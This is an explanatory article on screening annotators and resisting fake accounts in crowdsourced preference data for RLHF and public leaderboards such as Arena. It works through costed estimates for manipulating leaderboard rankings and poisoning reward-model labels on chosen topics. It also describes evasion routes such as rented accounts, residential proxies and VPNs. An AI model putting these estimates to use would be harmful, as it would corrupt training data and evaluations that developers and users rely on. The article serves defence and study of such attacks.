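# Screening annotators and resisting fake accounts in crowdsourced preference data

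## Preference data and the people who supply it

Preference data records which of two texts people liked better. Developers use it to train language models so that a chatbot's replies come closer to what people want, and leaderboards use it to rank finished models. Annotators are the people, or the accounts that pass for people, who make these judgments.

Many annotators are strangers to the people collecting their judgments. Some click without reading because they earn more that way. Others want a particular model to win, and one person may be running fifty accounts. Screening annotators means deciding whose judgments to keep and how much weight to give each person. This is harder for preferences than for other crowdsourced labels, because there is often no right answer to check against. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else may be cheating or may just have different taste.

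### From a prompt to a trained model

The best-known way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, the developer collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them. Third, the developer optimises the language model against the reward model.

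Suppose a prompt asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The language model writes two responses, a polite one (A) and a blunt one (B). An annotator reads both and picks A, which produces one comparison. Some collectors also ask how much better the chosen response is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but they commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to beat the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

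If several annotators judged the same pair, the collector combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, then learns to score the preferred response above the other. Next, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Annotators' choices therefore affect the language model only through the reward model, which also applies what it learned to prompts that no annotator saw, so a bad label on one prompt can harm responses to others. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that nearly all the same questions about annotators apply to them.

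The Bradley-Terry model connects choices to scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of picking A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. About 73 annotators in 100 should therefore pick A, and the other 27 are not suspect merely because they pick B.

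Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, and the vote for B changes the scores about 2.7 times as much. A surprising label therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, whether it came from a saboteur or from somebody who sincerely likes blunt emails.

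Leaderboards apply the same formula to whole models instead of single responses. Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, computes its ratings this way, according to its *FAQ*.

### Where the comparisons come from

Developers now take many comparisons from other AI models, which are far cheaper than people. Lambert reports that in academic work these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows what share of their data comes from people. Human comparisons have four main sources, which differ a good deal in what the collector knows about the person.

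Professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, they agree on long, detailed instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The vendor pays the workers, so it should know who they are, at least officially. The developer may see only a worker number unless the contract requires more, but someone who labels for weeks under one number still leaves a long record.

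Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk offer tasks by open call. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) sorts the known attributes of a worker into profile (age, gender, location, motivation), credentials (qualifications from outside the platform) and experience (the worker's record on the platform). It nevertheless describes crowds as people of unknown skill and motive, and cites many studies in which the platforms of the time coped badly with cheating.

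Public voting sites have the least information about the people who supply their data. A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads two responses from unnamed models, and votes before seeing the models' names. Anyone may vote as often as they like, though Arena counts only votes cast while the models are still anonymous. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, email addresses and Google logins for users who provide them. For other visitors, Arena has only the data it may log automatically, such as the IP address, device, browser and pages viewed. It also has few votes per person. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

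These votes are meant to rank models, but some of the data is also used to develop them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits the site to sharing conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them, to help them improve the models. The site removes personal information first. If votes are shared with the conversations, the company probably cannot tell which votes came from the same person, so any screening would have to happen before the site shares the data.

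The last source is ordinary users of a product. A chatbot occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better, or it has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The company can tie the click to an account and its history and, for subscribers, to a payment method. But these users never agreed to follow any instructions, and most leave few labels.

Arena now also collects votes from people who came to chat with a single model. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and it has counted those votes since 12 May (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The new votes favoured the response on the left, and Arena now corrects for this in its Bradley-Terry fit.

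### Why judge the annotator and not the comparison

Checking comparisons one at a time seems close to hopeless for subjective questions. On the boiler pair above, 27 in 100 honest people would vote for B, so a vote for B alone is almost no evidence of anything.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) divides poor votes on open platforms into apathetic (the user did not care), adversarial (the user wanted to push a model up) and arbitrary (the two responses were too close to separate). A single apathetic vote often looks exactly like an arbitrary one. Apathetic users may be easier to detect, according to the paper, because a collector can infer a ranking of models from each user's votes and compare it with other users' rankings.

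*SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for answers based on scientific literature, adopts a test from Chatbot Arena that illustrates the benefit of having many labels. For each new vote, the test computes p, roughly the share of past votes on the same match-up that were at least as high. At five randomly chosen points in the user's sequence of votes, it adds up −2 log p over all their votes so far and compares the total with a threshold that grows with the number of votes.

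If a user's votes all have p = 0.2 and the overall error level is 5%, the total after one vote is 3.2, below the threshold of 9.2, so the test does not flag the user. After twenty votes the total is 64.4 and the threshold is 63.7, so the test flags the user if it checks at that point, as one of its five. A fifth of earlier voters had gone at least as far on each vote, so no single vote was unusual, but it is unusual for one person to do this twenty times in a row. Someone with unusual but sincere taste could produce the same twenty votes, so a flag shows that an account is unusual, not that it is dishonest.

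Removing an account also removes all its labels, including those that would have passed any individual check. This helps against attacks made up of many labels that each have a small effect. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that roughly a thousand votes are enough to move a model on a leaderboard. However, wrongly removing an annotator discards hundreds of good labels.

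Screening annotators by their voting patterns depends on identifiers that stay the same over time. SciArena's test uses IP addresses, which change and may be shared by a whole university. Someone who takes a new identity after every three votes never builds up a pattern, and they will not stand out on a site where the average user casts fewer than three votes.

Comparing annotators with each other also requires several of them to label each item. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested spam filters on two datasets in which every annotator had labelled every item. One of them, DICES-350, contains the judgments of 123 people on 350 items of possibly harmful language. Preference datasets rarely have this much overlap. On Arena, for example, voters write their own prompts, so hardly any two of them see the same pair of responses, and the site has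 to compare how people vote on the same pair of models instead.

Testing whether a filter works also requires data from people already known to be spammers, which most researchers delete. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only two had kept both the spammers' answers and several responses per question.

### Kinds of annotator

Current checks have to distinguish at least seven kinds of annotator that differ mostly in their motives, which the collector cannot see.

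A careless worker intends to judge the responses but only skims them. A spammer labels without judging, usually to get paid faster. A strategic annotator has a real preference but exaggerates it, for instance by always voting for the shorter response, even when it is clearly worse, because they think models ramble. A targeted attacker labels honestly except on chosen topics, such as one company's products. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or organisation controls and uses to pose as a crowd. A colluding group consists of real people who agree on their answers when they are supposed to judge independently. An honest minority annotator reports a sincere judgment that most other annotators do not share.

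| Annotator | What the labels look like | Easy to confuse with |
|---|---|---|
| Careless worker | Sensible on easy pairs, near chance on long or difficult ones | An honest worker with a hard batch |
| Spammer | Always the same side, or coin flips, or a guess at the popular answer; often very fast | A careless worker, or the majority |
| Strategic annotator | Always in one direction and at full strength, even on near-ties | An honest minority annotator |
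| Targeted attacker | Normal on most prompts, one-sided on a few | A good annotator |
| Sybil accounts | Many accounts with the same leaning, often active on the same items | A group of like-minded people |
| Colluding group | Closer agreement than independent judges would reach | A group of like-minded people |
| Honest minority annotator | Frequent disagreement with the majority, in a steady direction | A strategic annotator or an attacker |

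Some researchers define spammers as people who answer randomly, others as people who repeat a pattern to finish quickly. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues examined, most spammers had answer distributions much like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer each time. In comparisons, the equivalent would be always choosing the left-hand response. If the collector shuffles the sides, an annotator who does this agrees with the others about half the time, as someone choosing at random would, but the raw clicks still show the pattern. A mild preference for the left is weak evidence of spamming, because Arena found one across its ordinary voters.

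The same annotator can also fit different rows of the table at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that most preference labels come from paid annotators inside managed production systems, and that their working conditions may bias their choices. A worker who is careful at nine in the morning could be careless by late afternoon, under the same worker number.

### Two kinds of error

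Any check on annotators can mistakenly accept a bad annotator or reject an honest one. Its false rejection rate is the share of honest annotators it rejects. For a given check, a stricter threshold lets fewer bad annotators through but raises the false rejection rate, so the collector has to choose a threshold that balances the two errors.

How bad a given false rejection rate is depends on what share of the annotators are bad. The DICES-350 organisers identified 19 of its 123 annotators as spammers. A check that catches 80% of spammers and wrongly rejects 10% of honest annotators would remove about 15 spammers and 10 honest people from that pool. In a pool of 1,000 with only 20 spammers, the same check would remove 16 spammers and 98 honest people, or about six honest people for every spammer.

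The harm from accepting a bad annotator depends on the type. In the earlier example of the two emails, 73% of honest annotators prefer A. If annotators who choose at random supply a fifth of all labels, A's share falls to 68%, so the gap shrinks but A still wins. If that fifth comes from accounts that always choose B, A's share falls to 58%, and B wins once they supply a third of the labels.

The harm from false rejections depends on why the check rejected those people. If it removes honest annotators more or less at random, the collector loses money and some precision, but if it removes them because they disagree, the collector loses a point of view. Fleisig and colleagues found that common filters often do the latter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues dropped the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, and the majority verdict on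 harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They suspect that many of the dropped answers did not reflect settled opinions, in which case the flips made the verdicts more accurate. But if those annotators were sincere, the flips made the verdicts less accurate, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which happened.

What counts as a screening error also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have authority to decide as a representative sample of the public. OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers that year let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless"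 as they saw fit and did not filter them on agreement. Rejecting an honest annotator who kept disagreeing with the researchers would therefore have been correct for OpenAI but an error for Anthropic, so a collector needs to decide on the annotators' role before measuring the false rejection rate.

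## Estimating what an attacker needs and what it costs

Before choosing any checks, a collector should also write down what attackers might do, which security engineers call a threat model. For preference data it needs at least five entries: what the attacker wants to change, how many labels that takes, how many labels one account may give, what an account costs, and what each action costs. Most of the entries will be guesses at first, but they are still useful because a check deters an attacker only if it makes one of them worse for the attacker. Clearer instructions, for instance, may help careless annotators a lot but do not make an attack harder or more expensive.

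The other entries depend on the goal. On a public voting site, the likely attacker is someone who wants a model to rank higher before a launch or funding round. In a paid workforce, it might be someone who wants a chatbot to praise one company's products. The collector should also note what the attacker can choose. A visitor to Arena writes their own prompt, whereas a contractor usually takes whatever is next in the queue, and this difference matters a lot for targeted attacks.

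### The cost formula

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which researchers from Google and four universities wrote in January 2025 with Arena's developers, turns these entries into a price:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account price + N × action price + fixed cost

Here N is the number of actions the attack takes, and m is the most actions one account may take. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. An action is either a vote or an interaction, where an interaction means sending a prompt and seeing two responses, with or without voting afterwards. The fixed cost is what the attacker spends beforehand on learning to recognise the target model's responses. The paper estimates this at no more than $440, based on model providers' prices at the time.

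On a site with no defences, m has no limit and actions are nearly free, so one account is enough and the whole attack costs about $440. Arena was never quite undefended, as it has always had bot detection and some prompt filtering.

In a large attack, the rounding hardly matters, and each action costs roughly the account price divided by m, the number of actions each account may take, plus the action price. If accounts cost $10 and each may take 50 actions, the account cost is 20 cents per action. Halving the limit to 25 actions would raise that to 40 cents, as would doubling the account price.

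### What it costs to move a model

To estimate N, the researchers ran a simulation on 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 Arena users. They added hostile votes for or against a target model, refitted the Bradley-Terry scores after every 1,000 interactions, and recorded when the model reached the rank they wanted. They assumed the attacker could recognise the target model 95% of the time.

Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Among the top five models, the only exceptions were swaps between third and fourth. Lifting the fourth above the third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third below the fourth took 3,125. The third model's score was hard to shift because it had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as the fourth. Moving the fifth model to first took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of all the votes in the data. Lower-ranked models needed fewer votes to move, and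 the model in 129th place rose four places with 381.

A rough calculation shows why so few votes are enough. The fifth model had 47,703 votes. Suppose it won 60% of them, ignoring ties. Adding 3,127 wins raises that to about 62.5%. If the votes were against an average opponent, the model's Bradley-Terry score would rise from 0.41 to 0.51. The leading models were close enough together that a small rise like this could move a model up four places.

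The attacker needs far more interactions than votes, because the site picks which models appear in each pair. The simulated board had at least 129 models, so any given model would appear in about one pair in 65. The 3,127 votes therefore required 206,000 interactions.

If each account is limited to 50 interactions, the attacker needs 206,000 / 50 = 4,120 accounts. At an assumed 10 cents each, the accounts cost $412, and the fixed cost brings the total to $852. At an assumed $10 each, they cost $41,200, and the total is $41,640. The table applies the same assumptions to two smaller goals and treats the interactions as free.

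| Goal | Votes | Interactions | Accounts | Total at $0.10 per account | Total at $10 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 | 360 | $476 | $4,040 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 480 | $488 | $5,240 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 | 4,120 | $852 | $41,640 |

A smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. Even the highest of these totals is less than a tenth of that, so a developer with a substantial budget could afford it.

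Raising the cost of each action can make an attack much more expensive. A charge of one cent per action would add only $2,060 to the cost of the fifth-to-first attack. But the paper estimates that each action would cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $453,000 in all, if the site rejected or discounted prompts that someone had already used. This rule would also discount honest visitors who ask a common question, and it may do little against an attacker who can easily recognise the target model, as its own developer often can.

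The 4,120 accounts would be hard to catch from the votes they cast. With 3,127 votes spread among them, most would cast one vote or none, which is too few for statistical tests on individual voters. Honest users average 3.5 votes. However, the accounts would look odd because they vote so rarely, about once in every 66 pairs.

According to the paper, a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote, and stopping this would be almost impossible. The paper therefore treats defences as ways to make an attack more expensive. When it was published, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings.

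### What accounts sell for

The gap between $852 and $41,640 comes entirely from the assumed price of an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* gives a few real prices. Its reporters went undercover in online groups that trade accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's data-labelling platform. One seller asked $70 for a European account, then another $30, then $50 more, and never handed it over. Another offered an Indian account for $25, a type few people want because Outlier pays much less in India.

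At $25 to $70 each, 4,120 accounts would cost between $103,000 and $288,400. Those two figures are asking prices, one of them from a swindler, and do not establish a market rate. A login for a voting site presumably costs much less, because Outlier accounts can earn wages and Outlier says that every contributor must pass identity verification.

Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. One dealer told AlgorithmWatch that he prepared ten fake accounts a day. At that rate, 4,120 accounts would take more than a year, and by then newer models would fill the leaderboard. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If a platform blocks half of an attacker's accounts before they do any work, each working account costs twice as much.

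On a paid platform the action price is negative because the collector pays the attacker for every label, so an attacker who gets into the workforce could make a profit while doing damage. The seller of the $70 account claimed to have one that earned $35 an hour. At that rate, it would pay for itself in two hours.

### Larger leaderboards

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 hostile votes, or under 2% of the dataset. With up to 10,000 hostile votes, some models rose by as many as 20 places. The best predictor of how far hostile votes could raise a model was the number of rivals rated up to 50 points above it.

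Combining two other kinds of manipulation raised one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. These gains came from which prompts and models entered the data and did not require dishonest votes, so checks on annotators' honesty would miss them.

When Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of hostile votes an attacker needed grew roughly in proportion. A couple of thousand hostile votes could therefore matter on Arena's code and search boards, which have around 100,000 votes, but would probably matter much less on its text board, which has more than 5 million.

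If the same proportion holds at that size, moving the fifth model to first would take about 9,400 votes instead of 3,127. Arena now lists about 300 models, so each would appear in about one pair in 150, and the attacker would need about 1.4 million interactions. At 50 interactions per account, that would require 28,000 accounts, which would cost about $280,000 at $10 each or $2,800 at 10 cents each. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which stopped at about 200,000 votes, and the gaps between the leading models have surely changed since then. Nobody tested the attack on the live site, and the main results assume that the attacker knows which models they are voting on.

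Fleisig and colleagues recommend that sites stop people from viewing many pairs without voting. An attacker with 4,120 accounts would then have to vote far more often, which would give statistical tests more data.

### From leaderboards to reward models

Neither leaderboard paper includes an experiment that trains a reward model on manipulated votes, so their vote counts are a poor guide to how many labels it takes to change a chatbot's behavior. The cost formula still applies, but the collector has to estimate N again.

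A model's leaderboard score usually rests on thousands of votes across all kinds of prompts, whereas a reward model's training data may include only a few labels on a given topic. An attack on one topic in the training data could therefore need far fewer fake labels than an attack on a ranking would need fake votes.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 compare an accurate response about one company's products with a flattering one. If 73% of honest annotators prefer accuracy, the accurate responses win 146 to 54. An attacker who adds 93 labels gives the flattering responses a majority of one. Those labels are less than 0.1% of the dataset, and at 50 labels per account, the attacker needs only two accounts. The effect on the reward model could be smaller or larger than these counts suggest, because the model also learns from the other prompts.

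This works only if the attacker can choose the topic, as a visitor to a voting site can. If a vendor assigns comparisons at random, the attacker's share of the labels on any topic will be about the same as their share of the whole dataset, so they would have to supply nearly a third of all 100,000 labels. Random assignment is an easy defence for anyone who controls which comparisons annotators see, but it is weaker when a topic needs specialists and only a few people see those prompts.

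### Spam without an attacker

Many bad labels come from people who are not trying to change the model. In June 2025, Inc. magazine described a large case, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. It involved Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 on Bulba Experts, a programme Scale AI was meant to staff with experts in relevant fields.

According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, spammers flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and ChatGPT text, and many were still paid. A former manager said there were no background checks, even when clients required certain degrees, and recalled that Scale AI once sent the team 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Some people the company caught came back simply by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

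A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be largely true, because contractors may have submitted a great deal of spam that Google never saw. The reporting includes no figure for how much got through.

Some countermeasures were crude, such as memos telling staff to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule rejects every honest contributor in a banned country. It is probably less effective against determined cheats, since all six workers AlgorithmWatch contacted in Kenya said they could get around the platform's location blocking.

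Vendors still face similar problems. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which hired two of the people Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Scale AI had advised supervisors to use an AI-text detector, but reviewers on the OpenAI projects are told not to use such tools, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead.

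Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response to sabotage the training. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. They may well be right about one person's labels, but when many raters do this, random choices and deliberately bad ones do different kinds of damage.

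If a share r of all labels is random, the measured gap between two responses shrinks to (1 − r) times its true size, and the collector needs about 1/(1 − r)² times as many labels to measure it equally well. With r = 0.2, that is 56% more labels. Deliberately wrong labels can reverse the result, as in the boiler example, and buying more labels from the same workforce does not help if saboteurs supply the same share of the new ones. Labels copied from a chatbot can also bias the result, because if many contractors use the same chatbot, its choices are counted as though many people had made them.

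Careless spammers and targeted attackers call for different checks. A spammer usually does badly on everything, so a few comparisons with known answers may expose them, and withholding pay until they pass removes the motive. A targeted attacker can easily pass the same test and may not care about the pay. To stop them, the collector has to limit how much each account can influence the results and look for unusual labels on particular topics or models. It also has to delete the earlier labels of any account it catches, which would not matter to a spammer who has already been paid.

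Arena does not pay its voters, so it faces little risk from people who spam for wages and has more reason to spend on making accounts expensive to obtain. A vendor with ten thousand paid contractors should probably address spam first, unless it knows of someone with a reason to target its data.

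## Checking identity and limiting accounts

The collector controls two terms in the cost formula. An identity check raises the price of an account, and a rate limit lowers the number of actions each account may take. Both depend on knowing whether two accounts belong to different people, which is hard to establish online.

### The Sybil problem

Peer-to-peer networks often keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines, so that no single bad machine can destroy it. This protection fails if one machine appears on the network as several, because all the copies may end up on it. Douceur named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and proved how hard it is to stop. Preference data has the same weakness, since a collector who gets judgments on a pair of responses from five accounts may be getting them all from one person.

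A network can check an unknown user through a trusted agency, its own tests, or other unknown users who vouch for them. Douceur examined what happens without a trusted agency.

The only direct proof that two accounts belong to different parties is a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pose as ρ participants. For example, if the puzzle has to be easy enough for someone with an old phone, an attacker with a thousand times the phone's computing power can pass as a thousand people. Everyone also has to take the test at the same moment, because otherwise an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass as one person after another, without limit.

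Vouching does not help much. If a site admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for, any q attackers who get in can admit as many fake members as they like. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with an old phone can get fake accounts admitted by showing a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that makes 100 fake accounts. Letting annotators refer their friends has the same flaw.

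Douceur's proofs cover systems without a central authority. Anyone running a data collection can act as that authority or use an outside one, so identity checks can still work. But a check is useful only if it relies on someone who has met the person or who controls something scarce. Douceur also warned against relying on such an authority unknowingly, because it may change its rules for its own reasons. For example, a site that allows one account per email address relies on email providers to limit how many addresses a person can have, and they have little reason to do so.

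### From email addresses to biometrics

A check may show that an annotator is human, that no other annotator is the same person, or who the annotator is. To stop Sybil accounts, the collector only needs to know that each annotator is a different person. The usual checks establish this rather poorly, and the stronger ones often also reveal the annotator's name.

| Check | Human? | Unique? | Named? | What a second account takes |
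|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or social login | No | No | No | Another address or profile |
| Phone number | No | No | No | Another SIM card or virtual number |
| Payment account | Weak evidence | No | Sometimes | Another card, possibly a virtual one |
| Identity document and face match | Usually | If the collector blocks reuse | Yes | Someone else's document and face, real or faked |
| In-person or biometric uniqueness check | Yes | Yes, apart from errors | Not necessarily | Another willing person |
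| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | Within one issuer | No | Another willing person or another issuer |

An email login shows that a person or program can open a mailbox. A login through Google or Facebook adds whatever checks those companies make. The earlier estimates assumed a price of 10 cents an account, which corresponds to these rows of the table.

Phone numbers cost more, but not enough to stop a determined attacker. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that people can easily get virtual numbers, and that neither phone numbers nor email addresses are scarce enough to show that two users are different people. A phone check can also work as designed without showing that the person with the phone is the one who plans to do the work. In an experiment by AlgorithmWatch, a man with a Kenyan phone number wanted an Outlier account that appeared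 to be in Spain. He began registering with the reporters' Spanish phone number, and they received the confirmation text. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID.

A payment check can mean charging a small fee or asking for a valid card. Adler and colleagues note that virtual cards get around the card check, that fees fall hardest on people with low incomes, and that a profitable attack can cover them. A collector who pays annotators has a better check because they can see where the wages go and can easily find, for example, fifty accounts that share one PayPal address.

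In a document and face match, the annotator photographs a passport or licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A pass links the account to a named person, so the collector can refuse a second account in the same name. The asking prices of $25 and $70 for Outlier accounts are the best available guide to the cost of getting past this check, though a poor one. Adler and colleagues report that by 2024, AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of almost anyone holding a supposed driving licence, and people were selling photographs of themselves with their passports. Checking the licence against official records catches some forgeries, but the American service that Adler and colleagues describe did not compare the selfie with the photo on file.

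A face match compares one face with one document. To prove uniqueness from biometrics alone, the collector has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, which is much harder. If the chance of wrongly matching two different people is f, the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest newcomer to a platform with N members is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose f, the chance that one comparison wrongly matches two different people, is one in a million. On a platform with a million members, where each newcomer is compared with every member, the check would reject about 63% of honest newcomers as duplicates. To bring this down to 0.1%, f would have to be one in a billion. Checking people in person makes it harder to use a fake face, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

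### Rented accounts

A real person with a real passport can pass any of these checks and then let somebody else do the work. AlgorithmWatch's reporters, posing as an account's owner, offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would work on it. One man in Kenya answered that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. One seller claimed that his account earned $35 an hour. At that rate, an owner who split the earnings evenly would get $17.50 an hour without doing any of the work.

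These account rentals exist to make money, but they would suit an attacker even better. An attacker who only wants to influence the labels can let the owner keep all the wages, so renting the account might require only their time.

Some people also share accounts without meaning harm. AlgorithmWatch reports that family members may take turns on one account, and undocumented migrants sometimes borrow accounts from friends for delivery work. The collector still cannot treat labels from a shared account as one person's judgments. If two careful people with different tastes use the same account, their labels could seem inconsistent and be mistaken for careless work.

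Checking an annotator's location is not very effective against rented accounts. Platforms can recognise many VPNs because their addresses belong to known VPN companies. The workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed instead used residential proxies, which route traffic through an address that looks like an ordinary home connection.

Repeating the face match during the work is probably the most direct defence against sold and rented accounts. It should catch a buyer who is no longer in contact with the original owner. It is weaker against rentals, because an owner who earns $17.50 an hour without doing the work will presumably agree to occasional face checks.

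### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and websites pool their records.

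These requirements seem to conflict, since a website has to recognise someone who comes back for a second account without knowing who they are. Adler and colleagues leave the exact design open. One common approach works like this for a woman called Ana who wants to vote on a leaderboard:

1. Ana goes to an issuer, such as a tax office, which checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before.
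2. Her phone picks a long random number, the secret, and computes a fingerprint from it. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the secret. The issuer adds the fingerprint to a public list, without her name.
3. When Ana registers with the leaderboard, her phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the name of the site. The same secret and the same site always give the same pseudonym.
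4. Her phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the pseudonym comes from a secret whose fingerprint is on the list.
5. The site checks the proof and looks up the pseudonym. It opens an account if the pseudonym is new and refuses if someone has already used it.

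The tax office knows which fingerprint belongs to Ana, but the proof does not show which fingerprint she used. On another leaderboard she would have a different pseudonym, and nobody could connect the two pseudonyms from the credential alone. Her IP address or what she writes could still reveal who she is.

Nearly every check on annotators is weaker if people can return under a new identity. The test for unusual voters in *Chatbot Arena*, for instance, follows people by IP address, so a new address starts a new record. A pseudonym tied to a credential would stay the same for as long as the credential lasts, so a public voting site could build up a voting record and keep a ban in force.

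Adler and colleagues name four areas that need care: equal access, free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and resistance to attacks and mistakes. For preference data, resistance to attacks looks like the hardest. Ana can lend her phone to someone else, just as she could rent out an Outlier account. Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders regularly re-verify, which would reduce lending but not stop it. The website can do little about lending because it has no face or document to compare.

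Adler and colleagues favour having several credential issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single body controls access. But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a site that accepts five issuers may give one person five accounts.

An issuer can also cheat by adding fingerprints that belong to nobody, and the mathematics doesn't prevent this. A government that wanted a national model to do well could create the 4,120 accounts from the earlier example, and in a country of 50 million people nobody would notice the extra entries. This is Douceur's result again, since the scheme can be trusted only as far as the authority behind it.

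Privacy also has drawbacks for collectors. If one platform bans an annotator for selling labels, no other platform can recognise them, and an annotator with an excellent record has to start again on each new platform. A vendor that needs qualified doctors would also need a second credential, because this one shows only that the holder is a person. Personhood credentials therefore seem better suited to public voting sites, which mainly need to count people, than to specialist workforces. British Columbia already has a Person Credential that Adler and colleagues consider closely related, but few collectors could require one today without turning away most of their annotators.

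### Setting a rate limit

A rate limit restricts how many actions an account may take in a given period. The right limit depends on honest users' activity, and the average is a poor guide because most visitors do very little and a few do a lot.

In this example, 1,000 honest visitors vote on every pair they see. 900 of them vote twice, 90 vote ten times and ten vote 80 times. Together they cast 3,500 votes, an average of 3.5 each, as on Arena. The table shows how many of these votes would be lost under different limits, and how many accounts an attacker would need for the 206,000 interactions that moved the fifth-ranked model to first in the simulation.

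| Limit per account | Honest visitors affected | Honest votes lost | Accounts the attacker needs | Their cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 300 (9%) | 4,120 | $41,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 700 (20%) | 20,600 | $206,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,200 (34%) | 41,200 | $412,000 |

Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 makes the attack five times as expensive and affects the same ten people, though they lose more votes. Lowering it again to 5 only doubles the cost but affects ten times as many people. On this site, a limit of about 10 looks sensible. A collector can make the same table from its own logs, preferably from a period before anyone had much reason to cheat, because otherwise the attackers' accounts will make heavy use look normal.

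It should also find out who the heavy users are. If eight of those ten people were the site's only regular Swahili speakers, a limit of 10 would remove most of the Swahili votes while affecting only 1% of visitors.

The period a limit covers matters as much as the number of actions it allows. If each account may take ten actions a day, an attacker who starts a month early gets 300 actions from each one and needs only 687 accounts instead of 20,600. Douceur's puzzles have the same weakness, because an attacker who can solve them one after another can reuse the same resources. To guard against manipulation before a model launch, a site should therefore limit each account's total number of actions that count towards a ranking, and use the daily limit only to slow down automated voting.

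Some sites may want to let people vote a few times before asking for an identity document. Suppose unchecked accounts get five actions and checked accounts get 100. An attacker who wants 206,000 actions could buy 41,200 unchecked accounts at 10 cents each, for $4,120, or 2,060 checked accounts, which would cost $51,500 even at $25 each. The arrangement is convenient for honest visitors, but the attacker will choose the unchecked accounts, so the document check adds nothing to the cost of the attack.

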